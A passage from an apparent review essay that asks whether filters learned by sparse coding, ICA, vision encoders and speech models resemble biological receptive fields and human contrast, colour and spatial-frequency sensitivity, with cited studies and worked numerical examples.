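Many current speech models do not learn this stage. Choi and Yeo note that leading systems either pass the waveform through a learned encoder or start from a spectrogram. Whisper, the speech recogniser OpenAI released in 2022, starts from a mel spectrogram with at least 80 frequency bands. The mel scale has finer resolution at low frequencies, so designers who choose it, as they did for Whisper's input and HuBERT's MFCC targets, build that resolution into the model. Finding it in the model's behaviour is therefore little evidence that learning from speech leads to human-like hearing.

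## How much does a similar-looking filter prove?

A recogniser with mel-spaced input resembles human hearing because its designer chose that spacing. When a resemblance emerges during training instead, researchers often treat it as evidence for a shared principle. For example, some argue that V1 uses a sparse code because sparse coding of photographs yields edge filters and simple cells in V1 respond to edges. This conclusion follows only if other principles would not have given the same filters, the filters did not come from how the images were prepared or how the network was designed, edge filters serve the proposed goal, and the brain acquired its own filters in a comparable way.

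Invented numbers show how much depends on the alternatives. Suppose a researcher gives sparse coding a 20% chance of being the right theory of V1, and that the right theory is certain to predict edge filters. If the wrong theories also predict them 90% of the time, seeing edge filters raises the 20% to only

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 0.22

If the wrong theories predicted edge filters only 10% of the time, the same observation would raise the 20% to 71%.

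### Many rules, the same filters

Nonlinear Hebbian learning, the family of rules that includes the spiking neuron of Savin and colleagues, explains why the first figure is closer to the truth. Brito and Gerstner start from a neuron that responds to an input x with activity y = g(w·x). Here w·x is the match between the input and the neuron's weights, and g is the curve that relates a neuron's input to its firing. If each weight changes in proportion to its own input and to some function h of the neuron's activity, then

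Δw ∝ x · h(g(w·x)) = x · f(w·x)

The weights depend on g and h only through the combined function f, so very different models can have the same learning rule. In sparse coding with one unit, h is linear and g has a threshold, as in the two-pixel example, where a unit responded only when its match exceeded 0.05. In ICA, g is linear and h is curved. Brito and Gerstner combined a neuron model fitted to cortical cells with a learning rule fitted to experiments on visual cortex, and again obtained a function f with a threshold.

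The rule moves the weights towards the direction in which the average of F(w·x) is greatest, where F is the integral of f. Take two filters whose outputs both have a variance of 1. The first always gives +1 or −1, and the second gives 0 for 80% of images and about ±2.24 for the rest. If f(u) = u, then F(u) = u²/2, and the average is 0.5 for both filters, so the rule favours neither. If f(u) = u³, then F(u) = u⁴/4, and the averages are 0.25 and 1.25, so the rule favours the second filter. If f(u) = −u³, it favours the first. On natural images, small edge filters are the ones that resemble the second filter, with mostly weak and occasionally very strong outputs.

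Brito and Gerstner tried ten functions on a million whitened image patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Seven of them, including those from sparse coding, ICA and the spiking model, gave a single neuron a small oriented filter. Reversing the signs of those seven gave random-looking patterns. The linear function gave no useful filter, and two symmetric functions gave small filters without a preferred orientation. An edge filter therefore needs neither a sparse population nor more units than inputs. In networks of 50 and 1,000 neurons that inhibited one another, the filters covered many positions, orientations and shapes. Network size affected the range of shapes more than the choice of function did, so even a match with Ringach's distributions of shapes would be weak evidence for a particular learning rule.

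Saxe, Bhand and colleagues (2011), in *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, compared five algorithms on data from three senses: ICA, sparse coding, two kinds of neural network, and K-means, which sorts patches into clusters and uses each cluster's centre as a filter. For touch, they recorded 1,248 grasps by volunteers who wore latex gloves and picked up objects dusted with white powder. The learned filters mostly covered a single finger and were larger on the palm, like receptive fields in a monkey's touch cortex. Filters from PCA typically spanned several fingers.

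The five algorithms gave qualitatively similar results in each of the three senses. All five matched macaque V1 on every measured property except preferred spatial frequency, and none produced the blob-like fields that Ringach had found. Saxe and colleagues trained about 60,000 models and reported the best settings for each sense, which risks overfitting. To check for this, they chose settings using one sense and applied them to the other two. The fits were slightly worse, but the pattern of successes and failures stayed the same.

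All five algorithms favour sparse activity, which could explain their agreement. But AlexNet developed edge filters while learning to label photographs, with no reward for sparse activity. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, studied a much smaller case, a network that learns to tell signals with short-range correlations from signals with long-range ones. Without any efficiency goal, a single neuron developed a filter confined to a small part of the input when the input values clustered at two extremes. When the values were mostly small and occasionally very large, the filter became a wave across the whole input, whereas ICA still learned confined filters from such data. The signals were artificial and one-dimensional, and the model does not produce orientation tuning, so it accounts for only one property of simple cells.

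The convergence is less complete for sound. Brito and Gerstner obtained filters confined in time and frequency from the speech of one male speaker, but they checked their five main functions against only three candidate patterns. SAILnet, the spiking network that Dodds and DeWeese trained, did not learn the checkerboard patterns that ordinary sparse coding finds in speech. A match with checkerboard-like cells in the midbrain would therefore be better evidence about the learning rule than a match with edge detectors is.

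### What the experimenter supplies

Much of a result can come from steps taken before learning starts, most of all whitening. Brito and Gerstner repeated their simulations with the filter that Olshausen and Field had applied to the same photographs. The strength of the photographs' components falls with frequency somewhat faster than this filter corrects for, so after filtering, a component at 10 cycles per picture is still more than one and a half times as strong as one at 100. This small excess was enough to make small networks learn patterns that covered most of the patch, like principal components. Smaller filters appeared only in the network of 1,000 neurons, where competition pushed units away from the strongest patterns.

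Brito and Gerstner concluded that network size and preprocessing probably explain the differences in filter shape between ICA and sparse coding. They also mention that V1 receptive fields may be small because each cell receives connections from only a small part of the visual field. If so, anatomy imposes the small size, and image statistics need not explain it.

Patch size and the pixel grid also constrain the filters. For all five of Brito and Gerstner's main functions, the best filter in a 16 by 16 patch was 3 to 4 pixels wide, and filters avoided the patch borders. For speech, the 0.6-millisecond filters of wav2vec 2.0 were too short to become cochlear filters. Built-in structure can also produce some resemblance without learning. Passi and colleagues' untrained network, which had fixed edge detectors, scored above chance.

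### The same shapes without training data

Lindeberg obtained similar filters without any images, by asking what the first stage of a general-purpose visual system ought to do. The assumptions are that:

- the stage is linear and treats every position alike, so it works by sliding filters across the image;
- smoothing an image twice has the same effect as smoothing it once by a larger amount;
- when an object appears at a different distance or angle, a filter of a different size or shape can give the matching response;
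- smoothing never raises a local peak in brightness or deepens a local trough.

With some technical conditions, these assumptions lead to the equation that describes how heat spreads. In its simplest form, with L the smoothed image and s the amount of smoothing, it is

∂L/∂s = ½ (∂²L/∂x² + ∂²L/∂y²)

The solutions are bell-shaped (Gaussian) filters, which can be round or elongated, and their derivatives are compatible with the same assumptions. The first derivative across an elongated bell,

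−(x/σₓ²) · g(x, y)

where g is the bell and σₓ its width, has one bright and one dark region side by side, like an edge detector. Lindeberg fitted this form to a recorded simple cell with a width of 0.5 degrees and a length of 1.5. The second derivatives of a round bell, added together, give a centre with an opposing surround, like the cells that supply V1.

Derivative filters also cancel out changes in overall lighting if the eye encodes the logarithm of brightness. Doubling the light adds the same constant, log 2, at every point, and the derivative of a constant is zero.

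In Lindeberg's view, these constraints explain why statistical methods converge. Images come from a world with these symmetries, so a system that learns well from enough representative images should arrive at similar filters. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly visual resemblance between recorded cells and filters with fitted widths. In its most idealised form, the theory also places filters of every size, slant and elongation at every point. It therefore does not predict which shapes should be common, which is where the learned filters and macaque cells differed.

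### Does orientation tuning make a better code?

If V1 has edge filters because they reduce redundancy, they should reduce it much more than other filters do. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) measures the difference on about 40,000 patches of 7 by 7 pixels. It compares PCA, ICA and a symmetric transformation with round filters against a random transformation that removes all correlations between pairs of pixels but has filters with no regular structure.

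| Filters | Redundancy removed, grey images (bits per output) | Redundancy removed, colour images (bits per output) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.125 | 4.069 |
| Round centre and surround | 3.151 | 4.129 |
| PCA | 3.161 | 4.132 |
| ICA (oriented edges) | 3.202 | 4.204 |

ICA's advantage over the random filters was 2.4% of the total reduction for grey images and 3.2% for colour, and it stayed at about 3% in larger patches. Earlier studies had reported advantages of about 20% for grey images and over 100% for colour, but Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce the large colour advantage on the same photographs.

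They then rounded the outputs of each filter, rebuilt the patches and compared the errors. PCA did best. ICA needed up to 1 bit more per output for the same error, because its filters are not at right angles to one another, which enlarges the rounding errors in the rebuilt patches.

ICA assumes that filter outputs are independent, which describes natural images poorly. Eichhorn and colleagues fitted a two-parameter model that describes how the overall strength of whitened patches varies and ignores the shape of the filters. Compared with the random filters, this model improved the fit to grey images by 0.287 bits per output, while ICA improved it by 0.088. The two-parameter model does well because filter outputs tend to be large together in high-contrast patches and small together in faint ones.

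Sinz and Bethge (2008) found that contrast gain control, in which neurons scale their responses to the surrounding contrast, can remove much of the redundancy in natural images. In preliminary results that Eichhorn and colleagues cite, combining gain control with orientation tuning gave an improvement of about 10%, and gain control alone was only 2% worse.

These measurements weaken the efficiency argument for edge filters, but they don't show that edge filters are useless. The tests cover linear filters, with gain control as the main extension, and measure a code's statistics or its pixel error. Eichhorn and colleagues suggest that orientation tuning may help with other tasks, such as working out the three-dimensional shape of objects. The efficiency argument is stronger in hearing, where Smith and Lewicki's kernels clearly outperformed Fourier and wavelet codes at low bit rates.

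### Orientation tuning before sight

A network starts with random weights and learns edge filters from photographs, whereas V1 neurons in cats and ferrets already prefer particular orientations when the animals first open their eyes. Light passing through their closed lids might explain this, but *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence* cites evidence that ferrets raised in darkness from before the age at which such light could drive their neurons also had orientation tuning. Direction selectivity, a preference for one direction of movement, does require visual experience.

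Learned filters and the visual cortex also share a bias towards horizontal and vertical orientations, but it may have different origins in each. In Brito and Gerstner's analysis of natural images, all five of their main functions favoured filters with these orientations. According to *The what and why of perceptual asymmetries in the visual domain*, studies of monkeys and ferrets found the same bias in the cortex of animals that had not experienced a visual world dominated by those orientations.

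Experience still changes the tuning. *An early phase of instructive plasticity* reports that orientation selectivity in ferrets is weak at eye opening and rises substantially over the first one to two weeks of vision. *Development of visual response selectivity in cortical GABAergic interneurons* reports that inhibitory neurons in ferret visual cortex become selective for orientation only after the eyes open. Kittens deprived of vision for their first three weeks develop normal orientation maps, but longer deprivation degrades the maps.

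Tanaka, Tani and colleagues (2009), in *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex*, fitted kittens with goggles that exposed them to a single orientation. Two weeks of this, starting between 16 and 30 days after birth, made neurons that prefer that orientation far more common. Starting after day 50 made them rarer.

Saxe and colleagues simulated an earlier goggle experiment by training their five algorithms on a mixture of normal photographs and photographs filtered to keep one orientation. All five learned too many filters for that orientation. They also reproduced the excess of neurons tuned to a tone that rats had heard repeatedly when young, and the receptive fields that span two of a monkey's fingers after surgeons join them. These are better tests than a match under normal conditions, because a theory in which experience plays no part would not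 predict the changes. However, the results support the algorithms as a group and don't favor any one of them. The simulations also don't explain the reversal after day 50, because they don't include changes in how the animal learns with age.

Efficient coding is compatible with inborn tuning, because evolution could have adapted the cortex to natural images over many generations. Learning could also begin before birth or eye opening, from activity the nervous system generates itself. A match between learned and biological filters doesn't show how the biological ones arose. In the cochlea, much of the filtering depends on the mechanics of the basilar membrane, so evolution is a more plausible explanation than learning from sounds.

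### What convergence can show

Defenders of these comparisons can reply that if sparse coding, ICA, clustering and a spiking neuron all learn edges, then the images must largely determine the result, and a brain exposed to the same images could develop similar filters without following any one of these methods exactly. Brito and Gerstner draw this conclusion, arguing that a model can be informative about biology even if some of its details are wrong. They also argue that receptive fields alone cannot distinguish between the models.

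Experiments that change the input support the reply. Olshausen and Field's procedure learned gratings when trained on images made of gratings, and Lewicki's learned filters like those of the cochlea from a mixture of sounds but not from animal calls alone. The reply is therefore persuasive as a claim that natural images and sounds influence the learned filters. It does not favor sparse coding over its rivals, and the convergence occurs only with suitable functions and suitably prepared input.

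Filter comparisons can still rule theories out. PCA and linear Hebbian learning fail to produce simple-cell filters from natural images unless the experimenter adds further constraints, and so do the sign-reversed rules. Failures that many algorithms share can also help locate an error. In Saxe and colleagues' auditory simulations, all five algorithms learned filters that respond best to slow changes in sound, whereas neurons in the cat's auditory cortex respond best to an intermediate rate of change. All five used the same simplified model of the ear and the stages before the cortex, so the error may lie in that model and not in the learning.

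Comparing filters cannot reveal errors in what a unit does with its filter's output. Two units may have identical edge filters even if only one reduces its response when the surrounding contrast is high. This reduction, called contrast gain control, appears to remove more redundancy from natural images than orientation tuning does.

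## Do vision models respond to contrast as people do?

Contrast gain control can be seen in how a network responds to patterns of different contrast. Vision scientists have measured people's responses to such patterns for decades, and researchers can show the same patterns to a network. Cai and colleagues compared 45 models with human vision on nine tests. Forty-three are trained image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The other two are references. One is ColorVideoVDP, a program designed to imitate early human vision, and the other is a baseline without an encoder, which presumably compares pixel values directly.

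Of the encoders, DINO, DINOv2 and the masked autoencoders (MAE) learned from images alone. OpenCLIP learned to match images with captions, and SAM and SAM-2 learned to outline objects. The encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion learned to compress images so that a decoder could rebuild them.

### An angle in place of an answer

A person in a detection experiment reports which of two displays contains a pattern. An encoder only produces feature vectors, so Cai and colleagues gave it two images, such as a plain grey field and the same field with a Gabor patch, and calculated how far apart the two vectors point:

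S = (1/π) · arccos( F₁·F₂ / (|F₁| |F₂|) )

S is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. For the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the angle is 5.7 degrees and S is about 0.03.

No value of S marks the contrast at which an encoder "detects" a pattern, so the researchers could not measure a threshold directly. If the encoder's sensitivity resembles a person's, S should be the same for all patterns at the human threshold, because people find them equally hard to see, and it should rise with contrast. To test both properties, the researchers took points along the human threshold curve, multiplied the contrast at each point by ten factors from 0.5 to 2, and calculated the rank correlation between the factor and S across all the resulting images. A perfect match gives a correlation of 1.

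Suppose a test uses only two spatial frequencies, and at each one S is 0.01 at half the human threshold, 0.02 at the threshold and 0.04 at twice the threshold. The score is then 1. If S is ten times as large at one of the frequencies, the score falls to 0.48, even though S still rises with contrast at both. An encoder whose sensitivity curve has a very different shape from the human one can therefore score about 0.5.

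### Faint patterns on a plain background

Six of the nine tests concern detection on a uniform background. Their human thresholds come from castleCSF, a formula that Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) fitted to the combined data of earlier experiments. Of the other three tests, two concern masking and one concerns the matching of visible contrasts.

| Test | No encoder | Best of the 43 encoders | ColorVideoVDP |
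|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial frequency, grey Gabor | 0.47 | 0.59 (OpenCLIP) | 0.55 |
| Spatial frequency, grey noise | 0.46 | 0.66 (OpenCLIP) | 0.78 |
| Spatial frequency, red–green Gabor | 0.52 | 0.84 (Stable Diffusion) | 0.75 |
| Spatial frequency, yellow–violet Gabor | 0.66 | 0.81 (Stable Diffusion) | 0.93 |
| Background luminance | 0.42 | 0.63 (MAE) | 0.90 |
| Pattern size | 0.90 | 0.97 (SAM) | 0.89 |
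| Masking by a grating | 0.51 | 0.95 (DINOv2) | 0.74 |
| Masking by noise | 0.67 | 0.98 (DINOv2) | 0.76 |
| Contrast matching (error, lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.26 (DINOv2) | 0.26 |

No encoder's responses matched the human detection curve. DINOv2 and the Stable Diffusion encoder responded most to intermediate frequencies, as people do, but at low frequencies the Stable Diffusion encoder's response fell much more steeply than human sensitivity does. The responses of OpenCLIP and SAM-2 changed irregularly with frequency. Human sensitivity shifts towards lower frequencies for coloured gratings, but the encoders' responses did not.

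The "best" column reports the highest of 43 values, so it is biased in the encoders' favor. Even ColorVideoVDP scored only 0.55 on grey Gabor patches, so this score can hardly distinguish human-like systems from others there. The encoders differ clearly from people in how they respond to background luminance. Human sensitivity rises with the square root of the light level in dim light and stays constant in bright light. Every encoder also lost sensitivity in dim images, but its sensitivity fell faster than human sensitivity does.

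People see larger patterns more easily, up to a limit. Most encoders also responded more to larger patterns, but this resemblance requires no learning. The baseline without an encoder showed the same effect because a larger patch changes more pixels.

### Contrast masking and the dipper

A faint grating that is visible on a grey card can disappear on corduroy. This effect, called contrast masking, makes a pattern harder to see on top of another with a similar spatial frequency and orientation. To measure it, an experimenter displays a grating (the mask), adds a Gabor patch to it, and finds the smallest contrast at which the observer notices the patch. Strong masks raise this threshold, but a barely visible mask lowers it if its stripes line up with those of the patch. The curve of threshold against mask contrast therefore dips before it rises, and this dip is called the dipper.

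A channel that responds steeply at first and more gradually later produces both effects. For example, let its response to a contrast c be

r = c^2.5 / (c² + 1)

with c in units of the contrast that is just visible without a mask. Suppose the observer notices any rise in r of 0.5. Without a mask, the patch needs a contrast of 1. On a mask of contrast 1, it needs only 0.76 more, and on a mask of contrast 10 it needs 3.3 more. The c² in the denominator, which holds back the response to strong patterns, is a simple form of contrast gain control.

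Cai and colleagues measured S between the mask alone and the mask with the patch. In DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, the patch contrast needed to keep S constant rose with mask contrast at roughly the human rate. The match was closer for masks of random noise, which produce no dipper in people. Both encoders scored well above the baseline, so this is the study's best evidence that an encoder learned human-like behaviour. However, the match is in the slope of the curves and does not show that any encoder reproduces the dipper.

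The result also varies within families of encoders. Two OpenCLIP encoders with the same architecture but different training data scored 0.40 and 0.88 on masking by a grating. The nine DINO encoders scored between 0.35 and 0.54, and the eight DINOv2 encoders between 0.72 and 0.95. DINOv2 was trained with a different objective and on far more images, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

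Ashraf and colleagues note that human masking curves for different patterns can be unified by expressing contrast relative to the detection threshold that the contrast sensitivity function predicts. An encoder with human-like masking but no human-like detection curve therefore lacks this link between masking and detection, at least across frequencies. The masking tests alone could not have revealed this, because the patch to be detected was always at 2 cycles per degree on the grating and 1.2 on the noise.

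### Contrast constancy

When a viewer doubles their distance from a striped curtain, the spatial frequency of its stripes doubles but their contrast seems unchanged, an effect called contrast constancy. Mark Georgeson and Geoffrey Sullivan demonstrated it in 1975 by asking observers to adjust a grating until its contrast looked the same as that of a reference grating at 5 cycles per degree. The settings followed the contrast sensitivity function when the reference was faint, but observers chose nearly the same physical contrast at every frequency when it was strong.

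For each encoder, Cai and colleagues searched for the contrast at which a test grating was as far in S from a uniform field as the reference grating was. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly reproduced the flat human settings at high contrast, except below 1 cycle per degree, where their responses were too weak. The other encoders' responses fluctuated with frequency or mostly disappeared for coarse gratings.

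The baseline's error of 0.27 is almost as low as the best encoder's 0.26, which complicates this result. If pixel values are proportional to luminance, the angle between a sinusoidal grating and a uniform field is arctan(c/√2), which depends on the contrast c and not on the frequency, so comparing raw pixels gives perfect constancy. A learned encoder that shows partial constancy may only have preserved a property of its input. Constancy is more remarkable in people because the early visual system weakens fine and coarse patterns, and later stages have to compensate.

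### What the design of the test decides

An encoder has no viewing distance, so Cai and colleagues had to choose how many pixels make up a degree of visual angle. They chose 60, which is typical of modern monitors, and describe the choice as arbitrary. A grating with 15 pixels per cycle has a frequency of 4 cycles per degree at this setting but 2 at 30 pixels per degree. A different choice would shift an encoder's curve along the frequency axis and change its score, but it would not make an irregular curve smooth.

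They also tried several measures of distance between feature vectors and kept the angle because it agreed best with the human data. Some of the agreement comes from that choice, which makes the matches less impressive, but the failures in detection are more convincing because they occurred even with a measure chosen to favour agreement. They used the same measure for every encoder, so the choice does not explain why some did better than others.

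The third choice was to change the encoders to accept unrounded colour values. Ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, spaced so that the steps look roughly even (the sRGB standard). At the luminance of most detection tests, one step changes the light by about 1.6%, so rounding would erase a grating of 0.5% contrast, which a sensitive observer can just see. The researchers kept the sRGB spacing, but they suggest that it, together with a shortage of dark photographs in the training data, may explain why the encoders lost sensitivity so quickly in dim images.

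Cai and colleagues propose that masking matched better than detection because patterns overlap everywhere in photographs, while barely visible patterns on blank backgrounds are rare, so encoders learn only about overlapping patterns. The rounding supports this explanation, because most of the training images could not have represented faint patterns accurately. But the DINO and MAE encoders also learned from photographs full of overlapping textures, and they scored only 0.35 to 0.68 on masking by a grating, so exposure to overlapping patterns is not enough. Another explanation is that human thresholds depend on the optics of the eye, the spacing of the cones and noise in the nervous system, none of which an encoder has. Training on more faint patterns could not easily supply them. In a reply to reviewers, the researchers call their explanations conjectures because their method finds correlations,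 not causes.

The paper's evidence on whether better models are more human-like is mixed. The main text reports no relation between the scores and an encoder's size or its performance on other tasks. But the supplement reports correlations of 0.55 to 0.8 between performance and the masking and matching scores for DINO, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. Size still showed no strong relation to the scores. Among the four DINOv2 encoders with extra "register" inputs, the largest had the lowest score on masking by a grating.

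### Why earlier studies found closer matches

Earlier studies reported more resemblance. *Human perception in computer vision* (2017) described a deep network whose responses to faint gratings peaked at intermediate frequencies. At high contrast, its last layers responded almost equally to all frequencies. *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022) built on the older proposal that human sensitivity comes from the visual system cleaning up the image on the retina. Li and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. A human-like sensitivity curve appeared when the networks had to remove noise or blur, but not when they only had to copy the image. Deeper networks were less human-like than shallow ones.

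Training a network to remove noise should reduce its sensitivity to fine patterns. The best linear method for removing noise multiplies each frequency component of the image by S/(S + N), where S is now the signal power and N the noise power. In natural images, signal power falls roughly as 1/f². If it is 100 at 1 cycle per degree and the noise power is 1 everywhere, the multiplier is 0.99 at 1 cycle per degree, 0.5 at 10 and 0.2 at 20. Fine patterns are weak relative to the noise, so suppressing them reduces the network's error. Training a network only to copy clean images doesn't have this effect, because there is no noise to remove.

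Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023), in *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, froze 240 trained networks and trained a linear classifier on each one's features to decide which of two natural images had the higher contrast. They then tested it on pairs in which one image contained a grating, lowering the contrast until the classifier failed. Sensitivity to grey gratings rose and then fell as spatial frequency increased, as it does in people, while sensitivity to coloured gratings fell steadily towards high frequencies. Both patterns appeared in all architectures, though at different depths, and were clearest in networks trained on low-level tasks such as removing noise.

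Cai and colleagues' objection to trained classifiers applies here. The images used to train this one to compare contrast have most of their contrast at coarse and intermediate scales, so it may have learned to give those scales more weight, and the curve would then partly reflect its training. The two studies also measure different things. A trained classifier can ignore the irregular parts of a network's response and use whichever features track contrast, so it shows that the response contains information about contrast. The angle S uses all features equally and shows how the encoder itself arranges images. Neither study measures what a network does with faint patterns when it carries out its own task.

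A network's architecture can also account for part of the resemblance. In *From Images to Perception*, Hernández-Cámara, Malo and Laparra (2025) used PerceptNet, a network whose stages imitate the pathway from the retina to V1, including a form of contrast gain control. They trained it as an autoencoder on about 200,000 photographs. They then measured how much its activity changed when an image was distorted, and compared those changes with people's ratings of the same distortions. Agreement was highest in the layer that corresponds to V1, even when the network had only learned to copy images.

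Agreement rose further when the network learned to remove noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1 or a slight blur, and fell with stronger distortions. A moderate penalty on activity, as in sparse coding, helped a little, but a large one reduced agreement. The researchers suggest that the visual system may be tuned to these levels. But they found the best levels by comparing scores on the human ratings, so the levels were fitted to those data, not predicted. They also varied the training of only one brain-like design, so the results do not show whether an ordinary network would agree as well.

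### Asking a model whether it detects a pattern

Multimodal language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text, allow an experiment closer to the human one. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave eight open models noise patterns at different frequencies and contrasts and asked whether the image contained a pattern. For each frequency they fitted the proportion of "yes" answers with the curve

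P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)

and took the contrast at which it reached 50% as the threshold. Here α sets the position of the curve and β its steepness.

Which model was most human-like depended on the measure of similarity. The sensitivity curve of Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the most human-like shape, with a correlation of 0.86, but one of the largest errors in absolute sensitivity. LLaVA-1.5 had the smallest error but a correlation of only 0.54. Most models were less sensitive than people to coarse patterns. Rewording the question, such as by replacing "pattern" with "structure", also changed the answers, especially in the InternVL2.5 models. People's answers also depend on how willing they are to say "yes", so psychophysicists include blank trials or make observers choose between two displays to control for this. The fitted curve does not account for it, because it sets the probability of a "yes" to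 a blank image at zero.

The study also tested whether the measured sensitivity affects other tasks. For two InternVL3 models, the researchers removed one band of frequencies at a time from photographs, keeping the total change in the pixels constant. Accuracy in recognising objects fell most when they removed the frequencies to which the model was most sensitive. Adding noise produced the same pattern.

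### Colour thresholds

People need a larger physical change to notice a difference in some colours than in others. On a colour chart, the colours they can't distinguish from a given reference colour form an ellipse around it. Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, tested whether more than 50 encoders, including newer ones such as Perception Encoder and AIM-v2, show the same pattern. For each of 18 reference colours, they sampled 250 colours inside the human ellipse and 250 outside it. They then selected the 250 of these 500 colours whose feature vectors in each encoder were closest to the reference's. The encoder's score is the number of colours in both the selection and the ellipse, divided by the number in either.

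The best encoder, AIM-v2, scored about 0.22, which the researchers interpret as weak agreement. They found that self-supervised encoders generally did better than supervised ones and that larger encoders did no better. But a random selection of 250 colours would share about 125 with the ellipse and score 125/375, or 0.33. If the procedure was as described, every encoder did worse than chance. That is hard to believe because colours inside the ellipse are mostly closer to the reference than those outside, so the scores may reflect an error or an undescribed step. Maps of the distances are more useful. In encoders such as DINOv2, the regions of similar colours were elongated, often in the same direction as the human ellipses, but their extent differed.

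### The frequencies that recognition depends on

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which spatial frequencies people and networks use to recognise objects, which detection thresholds do not reveal. They used a visual version of Fletcher's masking experiments, in which 14 people and 76 networks sorted grey, low-contrast photographs into 16 categories. Each photograph had noise added in one of seven octave-wide bands of spatial frequency. For each band, they found the strength of noise that reduced accuracy to 50%. Noise does most harm in the bands that recognition depends on, so these thresholds show the range of frequencies used for recognition, called the channel.

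In people the channel was one octave wide, the same as for recognising letters, and lay at about 28 to 56 cycles per image. The noise bands were also an octave wide, so the test could hardly have measured a narrower channel. The networks' channels were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise too coarse or too fine to affect people made the networks fail. The experiment shows a difference in use, the third sense of resemblance, because it changes the input and measures the answers.

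Later networks respond more like people. Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *VFA*, repeated the test on more than 1,200 models and found narrower channels in larger models and in those trained on more varied labelled images. One version of BEiT-v2 matched the human curve, but it was the best match among all the models tested. It also had extra training on labelled images and learned partly from a network trained with captions, so the match did not come from learning from images alone.

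Subramanian and colleagues suggested that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust to adversarial attacks, tiny changes to an image that cause a network to mislabel it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. Across control networks and networks trained to imitate activity in different areas of the human visual cortex, reliance on the human band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness. The researchers then trained other networks to depend on the human band by scrambling the rest of the frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. Robustness did not improve and sometimes fell, and the networks became little or no more similar to the human brain in how they represent images.

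Removing fine detail from a network's input images can make its mistakes more like people's. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, used a benchmark in which people had seen distorted pictures for 200 milliseconds and sorted them into 16 categories. Error consistency measures how far a network and a person fail on the same pictures, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree by chance on 68% of pictures, meaning both are right or both are wrong. If they agree on 80%, their error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375.

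| Observer | Error consistency with people | Share of choices by shape, not texture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP with blurred input | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Earlier researchers had attributed the human-like errors of Imagen, an image generator, to learning to generate images. Wolff and colleagues point out that Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels. Blurring OpenCLIP's input, with no further training, made its errors more human-like than Imagen's. Part of this improvement may come from matching people's accuracy, since error consistency cannot be high when accuracies differ greatly. But the best blur also resembles human contrast sensitivity at 200 milliseconds, and using that sensitivity curve as the filter gave an error consistency of 0.365, nearly the same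 as the best blur.

Wolff and colleagues conclude that the blur gives the network roughly the input that reaches the human visual cortex. Citing Li, Akbarinia and their colleagues, they assume that networks already have human-like sensitivity for longer viewing, but the detection tests of Cai and colleagues contradict this. The blur also conflicts with the channel that Subramanian and colleagues measured. On a picture 224 pixels wide, it leaves about 15% of the contrast at 28 cycles per image and almost none at 56, so it removes most of the band on which people's recognition seemed to depend. Viewing time may explain some of the conflict, since people in the masking experiment could look for as long as they liked. The method may also matter, because adding noise to a band gives a different estimate of the human channel than filtering the band out.

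## Do speech models rely on the same acoustic cues as listeners?

Speech researchers test which acoustic cues listeners and recognisers rely on by removing or changing one property of a recording and counting how many words each still gets right. The method resembles the image experiments that added noise to one band of spatial frequencies at a time to find which bands people and networks need for recognising objects. Changing the recording shows which cues a recogniser depends on, whereas a probe shows only which cues its activity contains.

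### The voicing of *b* and *p*

Voice onset time and starting pitch usually rise together from *b* to *p*, so a system can classify ordinary syllables correctly while using mostly one cue or mostly the other. Suppose that a listener and a recogniser both combine voice onset time (VOT, in milliseconds) with the pitch at which the voice starts (in hertz), and answer *p* if the total is above zero:

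listener: 0.2 · (VOT − 25) + 0.05 · (pitch − 120)

recogniser: 0.02 · (VOT − 25) + 0.5 · (pitch − 120)

| Syllable | VOT | Pitch | Listener | Recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural *b* | 10 ms | 110 Hz | −3.5 (*b*) | −5.3 (*b*) |
| Natural *p* | 60 ms | 130 Hz | +7.5 (*p*) | +5.7 (*p*) |
| Edited syllable | 10 ms | 130 Hz | −2.5 (*b*) | +4.7 (*p*) |

The listener and the recogniser agree on the natural syllables but disagree on the edited one, which has the short voice onset time (VOT) of *b* and the higher pitch of *p*. A 10 Hz rise in pitch offsets a 2.5 ms drop in VOT for the listener and a 250 ms drop for the recogniser. A probe could still recover VOT from the recogniser's activity, because the recogniser uses VOT in its calculation, even though VOT hardly affects the answer.

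Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026) point out in *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* that even a simple probe may pick up other properties that vary with the one of interest. For example, a probe for VOT trained on natural syllables might succeed by detecting pitch.

### What the layers contain

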